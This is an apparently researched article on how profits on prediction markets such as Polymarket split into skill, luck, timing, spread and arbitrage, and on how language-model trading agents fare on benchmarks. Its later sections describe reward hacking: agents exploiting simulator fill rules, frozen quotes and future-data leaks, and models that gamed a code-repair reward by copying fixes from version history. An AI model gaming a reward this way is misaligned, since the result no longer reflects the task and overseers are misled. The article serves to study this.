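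About 3.1% of accounts passed. They and the market makers, another 0.1% of accounts, took just over 30% of all profits. One of the researchers argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this minority drives the market's accuracy. Large profits did not reliably show which accounts belonged to it. According to TradeBytes (2026), only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and 60% of the "lucky winners" became losers when the researchers checked them on separate events.

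This seems to contradict Della Vedova, who says information doesn't decide who profits, but both could be right because he averages over very large groups. Suppose 3% of the 1.3 million active retail accounts win 10 percentage points more often than their prices imply. Those 39,000 accounts would have an excellent record, but they would raise the group's average by only 0.3 points.

The random-direction test is good at finding accounts that aren't just lucky, but it doesn't show where their skill lies. Suppose Ana buys a stale offer at $0.60 after news that makes the contract worth $0.95. Choosing sides at random would have lost her money half the time, so after enough such trades the test would classify her as a skilled winner. It would do the same for Cleo if she sold enough 5-cent contracts that pay out 3% of the time. Yet Ana judged events no better than the market would have a minute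 later, and Cleo no better than a fixed rule could.

Traders with inside information also pass the test. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that an Army master sergeant used classified information about a military operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 over thirteen trades. If the allegation is true, he had a forecasting edge, but only on questions about that operation.

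crypto.news reports that a team from London Business School and Yale flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did, but they were active in too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy.

A skilled trader can also fail the test. The researchers included accounts with as few as 10 trades, but Ana would need about 180 independent bets before her 6-cent edge clearly differed from luck. The remaining profit is a little under 70% of the total, and some of it must have gone to people who could forecast but hadn't traded enough to show it.

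### Knowing whether, and knowing when

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied geopolitical events that Polymarket lists under several deadlines, such as "US strikes Iran by February 28?" and the same question for March 31 and December 31. They call each set of contracts a deadline ladder. A trader can profit on a ladder by knowing whether the event will happen at all, or by knowing when.

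On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the February 28 contract traded at $0.20 and the December 31 contract at $0.75. Traders therefore put the chance of a strike in 2026 at 75%, and the chance that it would come by February 28, if it came at all, at 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. Write p for the price of the near contract, π for the price of the latest one, and G for p/π. If y and Y are the payouts of the near and latest contracts, the profit on one near contract splits exactly into

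$$y - p = G\,(Y - \pi) + Y\,(y - G).$$

The first term is the profit from "whether" and the other is the profit from "when". For someone who bought the February contract at 20 cents:

| When the strike comes | Profit | From "whether" | From "when" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 28 | +80 cents | +6.7 | +73.3 |
| March to December | −20 cents | +6.7 | −26.7 |
| Not in 2026 | −20 cents | −20.0 | 0 |

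Fan and colleagues applied this to 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts in 338 ladders. With gains and losses both counted as positive amounts, "when" accounted for $836 million and "whether" for $662 million. They then tested each account by flipping the direction of all its trades in a ladder together, and repeated this 2,000 times. From these tests they estimated how many accounts had skill after allowing for luck.

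| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Real skill, accounts in at least 5 ladders | 0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Real skill, accounts in at least 10 ladders | 1.6–1.7% | 7.0–10.7% |
| Accounts that looked skilled in the earlier half of ladders and did again in the later half | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Other accounts that looked skilled in the later half | 6.4% | 9.0% |

The first row suggests that nobody could beat the price at predicting whether these events would happen. But the test can't show much for accounts with few ladders. With five ladders there are only 32 ways to flip the directions, so an account has to profit in all five to reach the 5% level. Accounts with more ladders show a little skill at predicting whether events will happen, and those that looked skilled early were twice as likely as others to look skilled later. This skill seems rare and small, but probably not zero.

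The timing result is clearer but odd, because the skilled accounts don't seem to have known the dates. Fan and colleagues found that, after accounting for current prices, no group's buying over the previous 24 hours helped predict whether an event would happen within one or three days. Among accounts in at least ten ladders, the 337 with significant timing profits posted the order, rather than accepting someone else's, in 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for the others.

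These accounts may have been selling to people who overestimated the chance that the event would happen by the nearest date. In Fan and colleagues' data, YES on a strike before the end of January traded as high as $0.78 in the middle of that month, then expired worthless. Anyone who sold at that price made 78 cents a share. Because the strike did come a month later, the split counts the gain as timing profit. The seller might have carefully estimated when the strike would come, or might have simply posted offers above the midpoint in every busy market. To tell which, one would have to check whether near-dated contracts are usually overpriced. If they are, much of what looks like timing skill is profit that market makers earn from a known bias.

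These results all concern wars, ceasefires and diplomacy. The 338 ladders come from only 45 conflicts, and nobody seems to have run the same split on elections, sports or economic data.

### Do past winners keep winning?

Skill should last longer than luck, so several studies check whether past winners keep winning. In the London Business School and Yale data, 44% of skilled traders were still skilled on events outside the original sample, far more than chance would produce. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence in monthly performance, and they warn that even this may come from which traders remain in the sample. If people who lose money tend to quit, the accounts still trading the next month will overrepresent winners.

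Jia and Sun tested whether profits persisted from week to week in 1,101 wallets that had already achieved a win rate of at least 65% over 180 days. They excluded wallets that often traded both sides of an event, which should remove most market makers and arbitrageurs. A profitable week multiplied the odds of another by 2.63, which would raise a 40% chance of a profitable week to about 64%.

Much of the predictability in wallets' weekly results came from idle wallets. A wallet with no profit or loss one week is likely to have none the next, so its result is easy to predict. In the full sample, knowing whether a wallet was profitable one week improved the Brier score for predicting its result the next week by 7.5%. Without the idle weeks, the improvement was less than 1%.

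A simulated account that copied winning wallets made 283 small purchases shortly after theirs and gained $44.18. A single trade on Ether earned $56.07, so the other trades lost $11.89 overall. A live account made 20 copy purchases of about a dollar each and lost $3.04. The median copy cost 1 cent more per contract than the original, and confirmation on the blockchain typically came almost two minutes later. Twenty trades are too few to show whether the original wallets had skill, but they do show that a record can be hard to reproduce even when every trade in it is public.

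Correlated bets can make luck look like skill. If a trader buys ten contracts that all depend on the same election, one lucky result can look like ten correct forecasts. In Jia and Sun's simulations, 12.5% to 39.4% of the findings of skill were false when tests ignored this correlation, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% when they corrected for it.

Persistent profit alone doesn't separate forecasters from market makers, who earn the spread every week they keep quoting. A better test is to move traders to a task where only the forecast counts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compares markets with polls that ask people directly for probabilities, and it concludes that high earners in a market should continue to outperform when they join a poll of elite forecasters. Trading profit can therefore identify good forecasters in an experiment, but Polymarket's leaderboard is different because traders there compete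 with bots, and many are bots themselves.

### What share can the data assign to each strategy?

According to the Wall Street Journal, the top 0.1% of accounts made nearly $500 million, which was 67% of all profits. If so, winning accounts made roughly $740 million in total. Most strategies have no reliable profit estimate to compare with this total.

| Source of profit | Best available figure | Why it isn't a share |
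|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage on Polymarket | $1.1 million (strict count) to $40 million (wide count) | The counts cover different periods and disagree about which trades belong together |
| Arbitrage across platforms | None | Each platform's records show half of the trade |
| Speed | None | The order-book feed shows no accounts, and the blockchain is too slow |
| Market making | About $20 million for accounts classed as market makers, 2023–2025 | Most accounts that post orders fall into other classes |
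| Known biases | None | Makers and bias traders make the same trades |
| Platform rewards | None | Studies of trading profit leave them out |
| Skill of any kind | Just over 30% of profits, 2023–2025 | Includes market makers, speed, biases and inside information |

The $20 million comes from Blockchain.News' *Prediction Markets Driven by 3.5% of Users, Study Finds*, which gives an average profit of $11,830 for each of the roughly 1,700 market-making accounts in the London Business School and Yale study. The Journal's top group is about the same size but made about 25 times as much. Grouping traders by behavior evidently selects very different people than grouping them by profit.

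Arbitrage is about 0.15% of the $740 million in profit by the strict count. It would be about 5% by the wide count, which covers only one of the years. Detectable forecasting is at most about 30%, and probably well below that, because fast traders, market makers and people who sell long shots all pass the same test. The other 70% or so is a mixture of luck and undetected skill.

A proper accounting would split each trade instead of sorting accounts. If a trader buys at price q, the midpoint is M at that moment and M′ a few minutes later, and the contract pays y, then

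$$y - q = (M - q) + (M' - M) + (y - M').$$

The first bracket is the spread earned or paid. The middle one is the gain from speed, or a maker's loss to adverse selection. The last reflects forecasting, known biases, inside information and luck, though luck averages out over many trades. In the example of the minister's resignation, suppose the midpoint was $0.59 when Ana bought at $0.60, and $0.95 soon afterwards. If the minister resigns, Ana's 40-cent profit consists of −1 cent from the spread, +36 from speed and +5 from the later rise to $1.

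Nobody seems to have measured how much of traders' profit comes from forecasting across all of Polymarket. Doing so requires order-book prices at the moment of each trade and the identities of both accounts, which are in separate records. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) removes one obstacle by publishing the exchange's full trade history to April 2026. It also shows that guessing which trader accepted the other's offer badly distorts measures of informed trading. Trade counts are not standard across studies either. This archive has 1.2 billion trades, while Akey and colleagues, whose data stop a month earlier, have 588 million and Della Vedova has 222 million.

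Even with complete trading records, researchers would misclassify some profits. Earlier research cited by Fan and colleagues classifies nearly a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume as wash trading, in which linked accounts trade with each other, so a profit on one account can be a loss on another account with the same owner. One person can also spread a single strategy over several accounts, which makes each account's record shorter and any skill harder to detect.

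## When AI agents trade, does profit track accuracy?

Polymarket records people's trades but not their probability estimates, so researchers have to infer forecasting skill from results. An AI agent (here, a language model with software that lets it search for news and place orders) can state a probability before it trades, so researchers can measure its accuracy and its profit on the same events.

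### Profit and the Brier score

Suppose an agent gives probability p to an event whose YES contract costs q, and buys 2(p − q) contracts. (If that number is negative, it buys NO instead.) Write x for the outcome, 1 or 0. Its profit before fees is 2(p − q)(x − q). Because x − p equals (x − q) − (p − q), squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{2(p-q)(x-q)}_{\text{profit}} = \underbrace{(x-q)^2-(x-p)^2}_{\text{Brier gain over the market}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

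If an overconfident forecaster estimates a probability of 0.9 when the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, the rule buys 0.8 contracts for 40 cents in total.

| | Profit | Brier gain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (60%) | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| Event doesn't happen (40%) | −0.40 | −0.56 | +0.16 |
| Average | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

This forecaster is right that 50 cents is too low but exaggerates the gap. Moving only a quarter of the way from the price to 0.9 would give 0.6, which is exactly right. In general, a forecast that moves a fraction k of the way from the price q to the forecast p, q + k(p − q), has a Brier gain of k × profit − k²(p − q)². If the profit is positive, this gain is also positive for a small enough k. So if an agent reliably makes money with this betting rule, some blend of its forecasts and the market's prices is more accurate than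 the prices alone.

The agent may have very little forecasting skill, however. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0 to every 5-cent contract, and 3% of them pay. On average, it scores 0.0005 worse than the market and makes 0.2 cents per contract. This is Cleo's long-shot rule with an exaggerated probability.

Gu and colleagues prove a version of the identity for any proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes, and it covers arbitrage. For the three-candidate set that costs 95 cents, they use a score that depends only on the sum of the probabilities. The resulting trade is a tenth of a set, which makes half a cent whoever wins. In the identity, half of that profit comes from a better score, although the trader knows only that the probabilities should add up to one.

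The formula doesn't cover Ben's income from the spread, because his position depends on which takers arrive, not on p − q. An agent that accepts offers near 50 cents pays, say, a 1-cent half-spread and Kalshi's 1.75-cent fee, or 2.75 cents a contract. An agent exactly as accurate as the market then breaks even if it disagrees with the price by 5.5 percentage points and loses money if it disagrees by less.

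### How a better forecaster can lose

Profit also depends on bet size. Suppose an agent forecasts ten contracts that each cost 50 cents. It correctly gives one a probability of 0.80, but gives each of the other nine 0.55 when the true probability is 0.46. On average, its total Brier score is still better than the market's by 0.03, because the one good forecast outweighs the nine small errors. If it buys one of each contract, it makes an average of 30 cents on the first and loses an average of 4 cents on each of the others, for an average total loss of 6 cents. If it instead buys 2(p − q) of each contract, where p is its forecast and q is the price, it makes an average total of 14 cents.

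Something like this may have happened on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects language models' forecasts of live events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced it with more than 1,300 resolved events and scored the models on accuracy, calibration and economic value. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Forecasting* that frontier models matched the market on the quality of their probabilities but did not break even. Gu and colleagues report that every agent on the leaderboard lost money, although several beat the market on standard accuracy scores.

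Gu and colleagues' explanation is that common betting rules waste accuracy. They show this with an event that has three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecast is closer to the truth than the prices are, mainly because it puts less weight on the wrong favorite. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule that makes a bankroll grow fastest if the forecast is correct, divides each dollar in proportion to the forecast. An agent following it spends 64 cents on outcome 1, 32 on outcome 2 and 4 on outcome 3, and gets back 72 cents on average. Betting 2(p − q) on each outcome, where p is the forecast and q is the price, makes 14 cents, mostly from betting against outcome 1. In a second example, an agent that bets only on its largest disagreement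 with the market loses half its stake on average, even though its forecast is again more accurate than the market's.

These forecasts are very inaccurate. The one in the table gives 4% to an outcome with an 80% chance. They show that beating the market's score doesn't guarantee a profit, but not how often a sensible forecaster would beat it and still fail to profit. Gu and colleagues also prove that the 2(p − q) rule, with its equivalents for other scoring rules, is essentially the only trading rule that always makes an expected profit when the forecast beats the market's score and trades barely move the price.

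### Simulated bets and a month of live trading

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 archived forecasts that 18 models made about Kalshi and Polymarket events. The simulation used recorded bids and asks and assumed that trades didn't move the price. One of the five authors works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi has a financial interest in the results because it earns fees when people trade.

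The table shows five of the strongest results, as percentages of the money spent. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the return by twice the disagreement term. This gives the share of its disagreement that the model should have kept, in hindsight, to get the best Brier score.

| Model | Events | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return | Share worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
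| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,113 | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,140 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 866 | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | 842 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | 979 | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 | 16% |

The top three models were more accurate than the market and made money. GPT-5.5 with prompt B also made money, with a 95% interval of 2% to 33%, even though it was less accurate than the market. By the argument above, its forecasts must have contained some information that the price did not, but it should have moved only about a quarter of the way from the price to its own forecast.

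Most of the 18 models lost money, and among the weaker ones, accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. DeepSeek R1's accuracy gap to the market was about three times GPT-5.2's, but it lost 5.4%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1 was far more accurate than DeepSeek R1 but lost 9.1%. Ranking the models by profit would separate the best from the rest, but it would not reliably order the rest by accuracy.

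The betting rule mattered about as much as the choice of model. For the three models that beat the market, betting 2(p − q) returned 16 to 24 percentage points more than sizing bets by a Kelly-style ratio.

Gu and colleagues then gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It made 1,605 forecasts, traded in 129 markets, and ended with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The researchers attributed about nine-tenths of the gain to accuracy and the rest to disagreement.

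That breakdown is based on too few outcomes (129). Once p and q are fixed, the profit from this rule differs from the Brier gain by a constant, so the two are equally noisy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect a Brier edge of 0.02 over the market four times out of five, and about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01.

The pilot's best statistical support is its annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) of 3.35, with a 90% interval of 0.9 to 6.1. That interval looks too narrow, because over 26 days a ratio of 3.35 puts the average daily return only about 0.9 standard errors above zero.

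The agent also adjusted its positions every two hours to match its latest disagreement with the price, rather than holding its bets until the outcome. It could therefore profit by predicting where the price would go next, even if it was no better than the market at predicting the event. Gu and colleagues present the pilot as a check that the rule can survive real fees and spreads, which fairly describes what it showed.

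### Six models with $10,000 each

In the largest real-money test, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model could search the web, take notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed list of 29 market series. From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket with real money, choosing their own markets.

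| Model | Kalshi trades | Wins among positions held to resolution | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades |

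Zhang and colleagues conclude that initial prediction accuracy was the main driver of success. The two worst performers on Kalshi had the lowest win rates, but the best performer had only the fourth-highest. The rank correlation between win rate and return is 0.66, which is not statistically significant with six models. On Polymarket, the Grok 4.20 checkpoint won 71.4% of its settled positions but had the second-worst return, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. The Grok figure comes from only 18 trades.

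As with human traders, these win rates mean little without the prices paid. Zhang and colleagues report no Brier scores and list calibration as future work. Their prompt told the models to estimate a true probability for each bet on an outcome, and they kept the full reasoning transcripts, so they could probably recover many of the forecasts and compare them with the prices.

The losses have several possible causes, including trading costs, and the paper doesn't measure how much each contributed. The models could only accept existing offers, spreads were often 2 to 5 cents, and between half and five-sixths of positions were closed before resolution. With a 3-cent spread and Kalshi's general fee, a round trip at 50 cents costs 6.5 cents per contract. An account that bought and sold $15,000 worth of contracts that way would lose about $1,950, even with no bad forecasts. Since the accounts started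 with $10,000, that is a modest amount of trading for 57 days.

Bad forecasts surely contributed too. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets, and Grok 4.1 Fast won only 15.8% of its weather positions. Bet sizing also hurt returns. The Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% on February 6, then lost 9% in one session on February 11, when several related positions lost together.

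Zhang and colleagues contrast an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi with 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure seems too high for that period. The accounts were already down an average of 13.8% by February 14 and finished down 24%, so they lost about 12% of their remaining money after that date. The models still clearly did better on Polymarket. They may have picked better markets there, but they also made far fewer trades, and Polymarket wasn't charging fees on markets such as NBA games at the time. Four newer models traded simulated money for three days in March, which is too short a period to draw conclusions from.

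### The same forecasts, from −55% to +16%

Wang and colleagues replayed 58 archived forecasts from Raven-Agent, their own trading agent on Polymarket, under five betting rules. They changed only the rule and kept the markets, prices and probabilities the same.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
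| $10 whenever the edge is above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same trades, stakes set by a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by saying 50% every time. The agent lost more than half its stakes or made 16%, depending on the betting rule. Betting in proportion to the edge did worst because the agent's largest disagreements with the market were often its own mistakes. In Gu and colleagues' simulations of poor forecasters, every rule lost money, and the one that raised its bets least as disagreement grew lost the least.

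One archived trade suggests how such mistakes arise. On March 20, Polymarket gave crude oil a 65% chance of reaching $100 by the end of the month. Raven-Agent estimated 18%, partly because notes on the event page referred to oil above $70. A 65% price with 11 days left suggests that oil was already much closer to $100, so the agent was probably relying on old information. It recommended staking 18% of its bankroll on NO.

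The one profitable rule may also have benefited from longshot bias, the tendency for unlikely outcomes to be overpriced. The quarter-Kelly rule stakes a quarter of (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bankroll, before any caps, where p is the estimated probability and q is the price. With a 5-point edge, that is 12.5% of the bankroll on a 90-cent contract and only 1.8% on a 30-cent one, so for the same edge the rule bets more on near-certain contracts. Raven-Agent's screening also looks for prices that show longshot bias, and all seven open positions in the published snapshot were on NO. Wang and colleagues don't break down the profit by price, so we can't tell how much of the 15.9% came from betting against long shots.

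Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0% for that return, but the interval does not account for any correlation between bets on the same oil or Bitcoin price. When they added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent and bet $10 on each, the combined return was 5.9%, with an interval that included zero. The agent's live account had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

### When the wrong accuracy improves

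In *The Losing Winner*, a study of Bitcoin rather than event contracts, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to say whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Reinforcement learning gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model classified days significantly more accurately than the untrained one but earned less in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report a return of −14.8% for the most accurate version.

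Jang and colleagues blame a reward that ignores the size of price moves. If a model is right on nine days when Bitcoin moves 0.2% and wrong on one day when it moves 3%, it is 90% accurate but loses 1.2%. For event contracts, the Brier score is a better measure than this kind of accuracy because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. However, it weights every event equally, even when the bets do not.

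Profit alone can also be a misleading way to judge agents that trade stocks. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), no agent had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the overall market would explain, and a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of them. The agents picked the right kind of news but traded on it too late.

### Have agents learned to profit without forecasting?

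Arora and Malpani (2026) came closest to testing this in *PredictionMarketBench*, because they recommended earning the spread in their prompt. They told the model that makers pay a quarter of the taker fee, and advised it to strongly prefer resting orders and consider posting orders inside the spread. The benchmark replays Kalshi order books recorded in January 2026 for four events, covering Bitcoin, New York's temperature, college football and an NFL game. Each trader starts with $1,000 per event and can act every five minutes.

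| Trader | Contracts | Profit | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Random small orders | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Price rule, mostly resting orders | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The price rule buys when a contract's price is unusually low compared with its recent average and sells when it is unusually high. It uses no information about the events. GPT-4.1 nano lost almost as much per contract as random trading did, and far more in total because the model traded 25 times as many contracts. Kalshi's taker fee is at most 1.75 cents, so fees explain no more than a third of the model's loss per contract. Arora and Malpani attribute much of the loss to contracts that resolved against the model.

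The results don't include how many of the model's orders were resting orders, so we can't tell whether it ignored the advice or followed it badly. The test was also very small, and 96% of the price rule's profit came from the Bitcoin event. GPT-4.1 nano was a small model even in January, so its failure is weak evidence about whether current systems could make markets.

Zhang and colleagues' prompt also listed "market-making" as a way to profit, but the term there meant buying contracts and selling them before resolution. The models couldn't post offers, so they paid the spread on every trade. Simulations and short live tests like these also give agents little chance to find arbitrage. No language model in a published run seems to have worked out by itself that it could profit from complete sets. Raven-Agent's preference for overpriced long shots came from its designers' screening rules.

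Zhang and colleagues plan to add resting orders to Prediction Arena, which ranks agents by account value. An agent could then raise its account value by earning the spread from takers, without improving its forecasts.

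## What would an AI trained on trading profit learn?

If an agent can raise its account value by earning the spread, training it to increase account value should push it toward doing so. Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the reward is the change in account value, a dollar from a stale offer adds as much to it as a dollar from a good forecast.

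### How long each strategy takes to show

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.52 and Ana buys YES at 50 cents. She gains 2 cents on average, but each bet wins or loses about 50. If a strategy gains μ per trade on average, with a standard deviation of σ, its average profit stands two standard errors above zero after

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

independent trades. For Ana that is (100/2)², or 2,500 resolved bets. Someone who buys a complete set for half a cent less than it pays sees the profit on the first trade.

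| Strategy (before fees) | Average gain, cents | Standard deviation, cents | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set, half a cent locked in | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Same set, but one attempt in 20 loses 3 cents because a price moves between orders | 0.33 | 0.76 | 22 |
| Ben's quotes, if the price typically moves 3 cents before he closes the position | 0.7 | 3 | 73 |
| Cleo's NO contracts at 95 cents, worth 97 | 2 | 17 | 291 |
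| Forecast with a 10-point edge at 50 cents | 10 | 49 | 96 |
| Forecast with a 2-point edge at 50 cents | 2 | 50 | 2,500 |

Fees make this worse for the small forecasting edge. Kalshi's general taker fee reduces Ana's edge to a quarter of a cent, so she would need about 160,000 bets.

Averaged over enough trades, reinforcement learning updates favor whatever earns more, even if profits are noisy, so they would favor forecasting bets, which earn 2 cents on average, over complete sets, which earn half a cent every time. But after 100 trades of each kind, there is still a 38% chance that the forecasting bets have a lower average profit than the complete sets, so early updates will often favor the complete sets.

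The 2,500 bets also have to be on separate events. When a model attempts one question eight times, all eight share an outcome. If five of them bought YES and the event happened by luck, training reinforces whatever those five had in common. Two recent training sets are smaller than that. The forecaster in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) learned from 2,113 questions, about three-quarters of them on politics, crypto or finance, where many outcomes are correlated. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies 1,338 training events. Repeating the same questions adds little, because the model can start to learn the answers.

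The argument weakens as forecasters improve. With a 10-point edge, 96 bets are enough, fewer than Cleo's rule needs. The three best models in Gu and colleagues' simulation returned 27% to 39% on the money they spent, which on 50-cent contracts would mean an edge of roughly 13 to 20 points. If such returns hold up in live trading, a strong model can learn from forecasting despite the noise. A model that starts with a 2-point edge will probably find the less noisy strategies first.

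### Using the same money again

If Ana's event resolves in 90 days, her 2 cents are a 4% return on the 50 cents she tied up. A trader who earns half a percent on an arbitrage every day makes 45% over the same 90 days, or 57% with compounding. Wang and colleagues' Raven-Agent accounts for this difference by ranking possible trades by expected return per month and keeping the top four. Its formula would give Ana's bet 1.3% a month and the daily arbitrage 15%.

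Capital bet on short-dated forecasts can be reused too. A 2-point edge on tomorrow's temperature returns 4% a day before fees, far more than the arbitrage. A profit reward therefore discourages long-range forecasting more than forecasting in general, and gives an agent more reason to study tomorrow's weather than next year's election. After Kalshi's taker fee, though, the daily forecast returns about half a percent, like the arbitrage, and its returns are noisier.

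The length of a training episode matters in a similar way. If the episode ends after a day, a 90-day bet hasn't resolved, and the simulator has to value it at the current market price. Ana's correct 0.52 then earns nothing unless other traders move the price toward it that day. The agent would learn to predict tomorrow's price rather than the event.

Not everyone can earn the 45%. Half a percent a day on $10,000 is $50, and by Gebele and colleagues' strict count, all arbitrage profit on Polymarket came to about $800 a day in the year to April 2025. An account of $1 million would have to make $5,000 a day, about six times that total. Competition has also cut the median profit per conversion to about 8 cents, so making $50 would take more than 600 conversions of that size. In the three-candidate example, Kalshi's fee took most of the 5-cent gap, and the remaining half-percent was locked up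 until the election. Reusing the money daily requires markets that resolve quickly or positions that can be converted into cash.

An agent in training may never reach these limits. Arora and Malpani give each trader $1,000 per event, so a return of half a percent a day is $5, which a few mispriced sets would cover. The agent could learn a strategy that earns almost nothing at the scale where someone wants to use it.

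The rules of the environment also determine which strategies are possible. An agent that can only accept existing offers can't make markets, which rules out Ben's strategy in the table. If it acts every 15 minutes or less often, as the models in Prediction Arena did, it is too slow to compete for stale offers. It could still buy complete sets or sell every long shot.

### What a simulated market adds

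Wang and colleagues argue that large-scale training on live prediction markets is infeasible because every exploratory trade spends real money on a market that takes days to resolve. Waiting for thousands of separate events is a larger obstacle than the money, since 2,500 one-contract bets at 50 cents each tie up only $1,250. Simulators that replay recorded markets remove the wait, but they also credit profits that a real exchange wouldn't pay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and a simulated exchange has several such loopholes.

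A careless simulator can overstate profit by filling orders that wouldn't fill in the real market. Suppose Ben bids 49 cents for 100 contracts when bids for 1,000 contracts are already waiting at that price. If a taker sells 100, the traders ahead of Ben buy them all, but the simulator fills his order because a trade happened at 49 cents, and it credits him with a cent of spread on each contract. When bad news arrives and takers sell 5,000, Ben's order fills in both the simulator and the real market. His real fills are therefore mostly bad trades, while his simulated fills include the good ones as well.

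Arora and Malpani guard against this by putting the agent's order behind the volume already displayed. But their price rule still had 94.5% of its orders filled in the Bitcoin event that made it profitable, which seems high for a strategy that mostly waits for takers. The published totals aren't enough to determine whether a real trader would have received the same fills. The problem is harder on Polymarket, where the public data give only the total size at each price. Lejmi (2026) therefore had to invent the individual orders in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*. The software removed one waiting order at random whenever the total fell without a trade.

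An agent can also exploit quotes that stay frozen while it thinks. If the simulator stops the clock while a language model spends 30 seconds reading the newspaper report about the minister, Ben's 60-cent offer is still there when the model finishes. Young measured a 347-millisecond lag on Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts, but in a replay that doesn't simulate delay, the agent can take as long as it wants to trade on that lag. Arora and Malpani list latency among the things their simulator leaves out.

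Recorded traders also don't react to the agent. In one of the basketball gaps that Cheng and colleagues found, 15 sets were on offer for 16 seconds at a profit of about a cent each. A real trader could buy them once and make about 15 cents. In a replay that reloads the recorded order book every second, the offers reappear each time because nobody bought them in the recording. The agent could buy 240 sets and make about $2.40.

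The most valuable loophole is seeing a price or document from the future. Ye and colleagues filter news by calendar day, so an agent forecasting on March 10 can read an article from that evening. The error should be small because they score probabilities rather than trades and stop asking for forecasts two days before an event closes. But if someone added a trading simulator to the same archive, the agent could read the evening news and buy at that morning's price. Young's dataset has a similar problem on a shorter timescale. It pairs each Polymarket quote with the nearest Binance price within 750 milliseconds on either side, so an agent given those pairs would sometimes see a Binance price from after the quote.

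Models do find such leaks. In *Maco-RL* (2026), language models learning to repair software earned the reward by retrieving the correct fix from the project's version history or copying the missing function from another folder. The researchers had to delete the history and the spare copies. An agent that can search a simulated exchange's files might find next week's prices the same way. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stricter precaution for questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. It trains only on questions that are still unresolved at the time, so no web search can return the answer.

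### Published runs with profit as the reward

No published run seems to have trained a language model on its trading profit in prediction markets, so any claim about what such a model would learn is a prediction based on related cases.

Lejmi's run is the closest example, although it trained a small neural network to make markets, not a language model. Lejmi trained the network on recordings of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts from four days in April and May 2026 and tested it on a fifth day in June. The basic reward at each step was the spread earned on its trades plus the change in value of its holdings, which together equal the change in its portfolio's value. Lejmi charged no fees.

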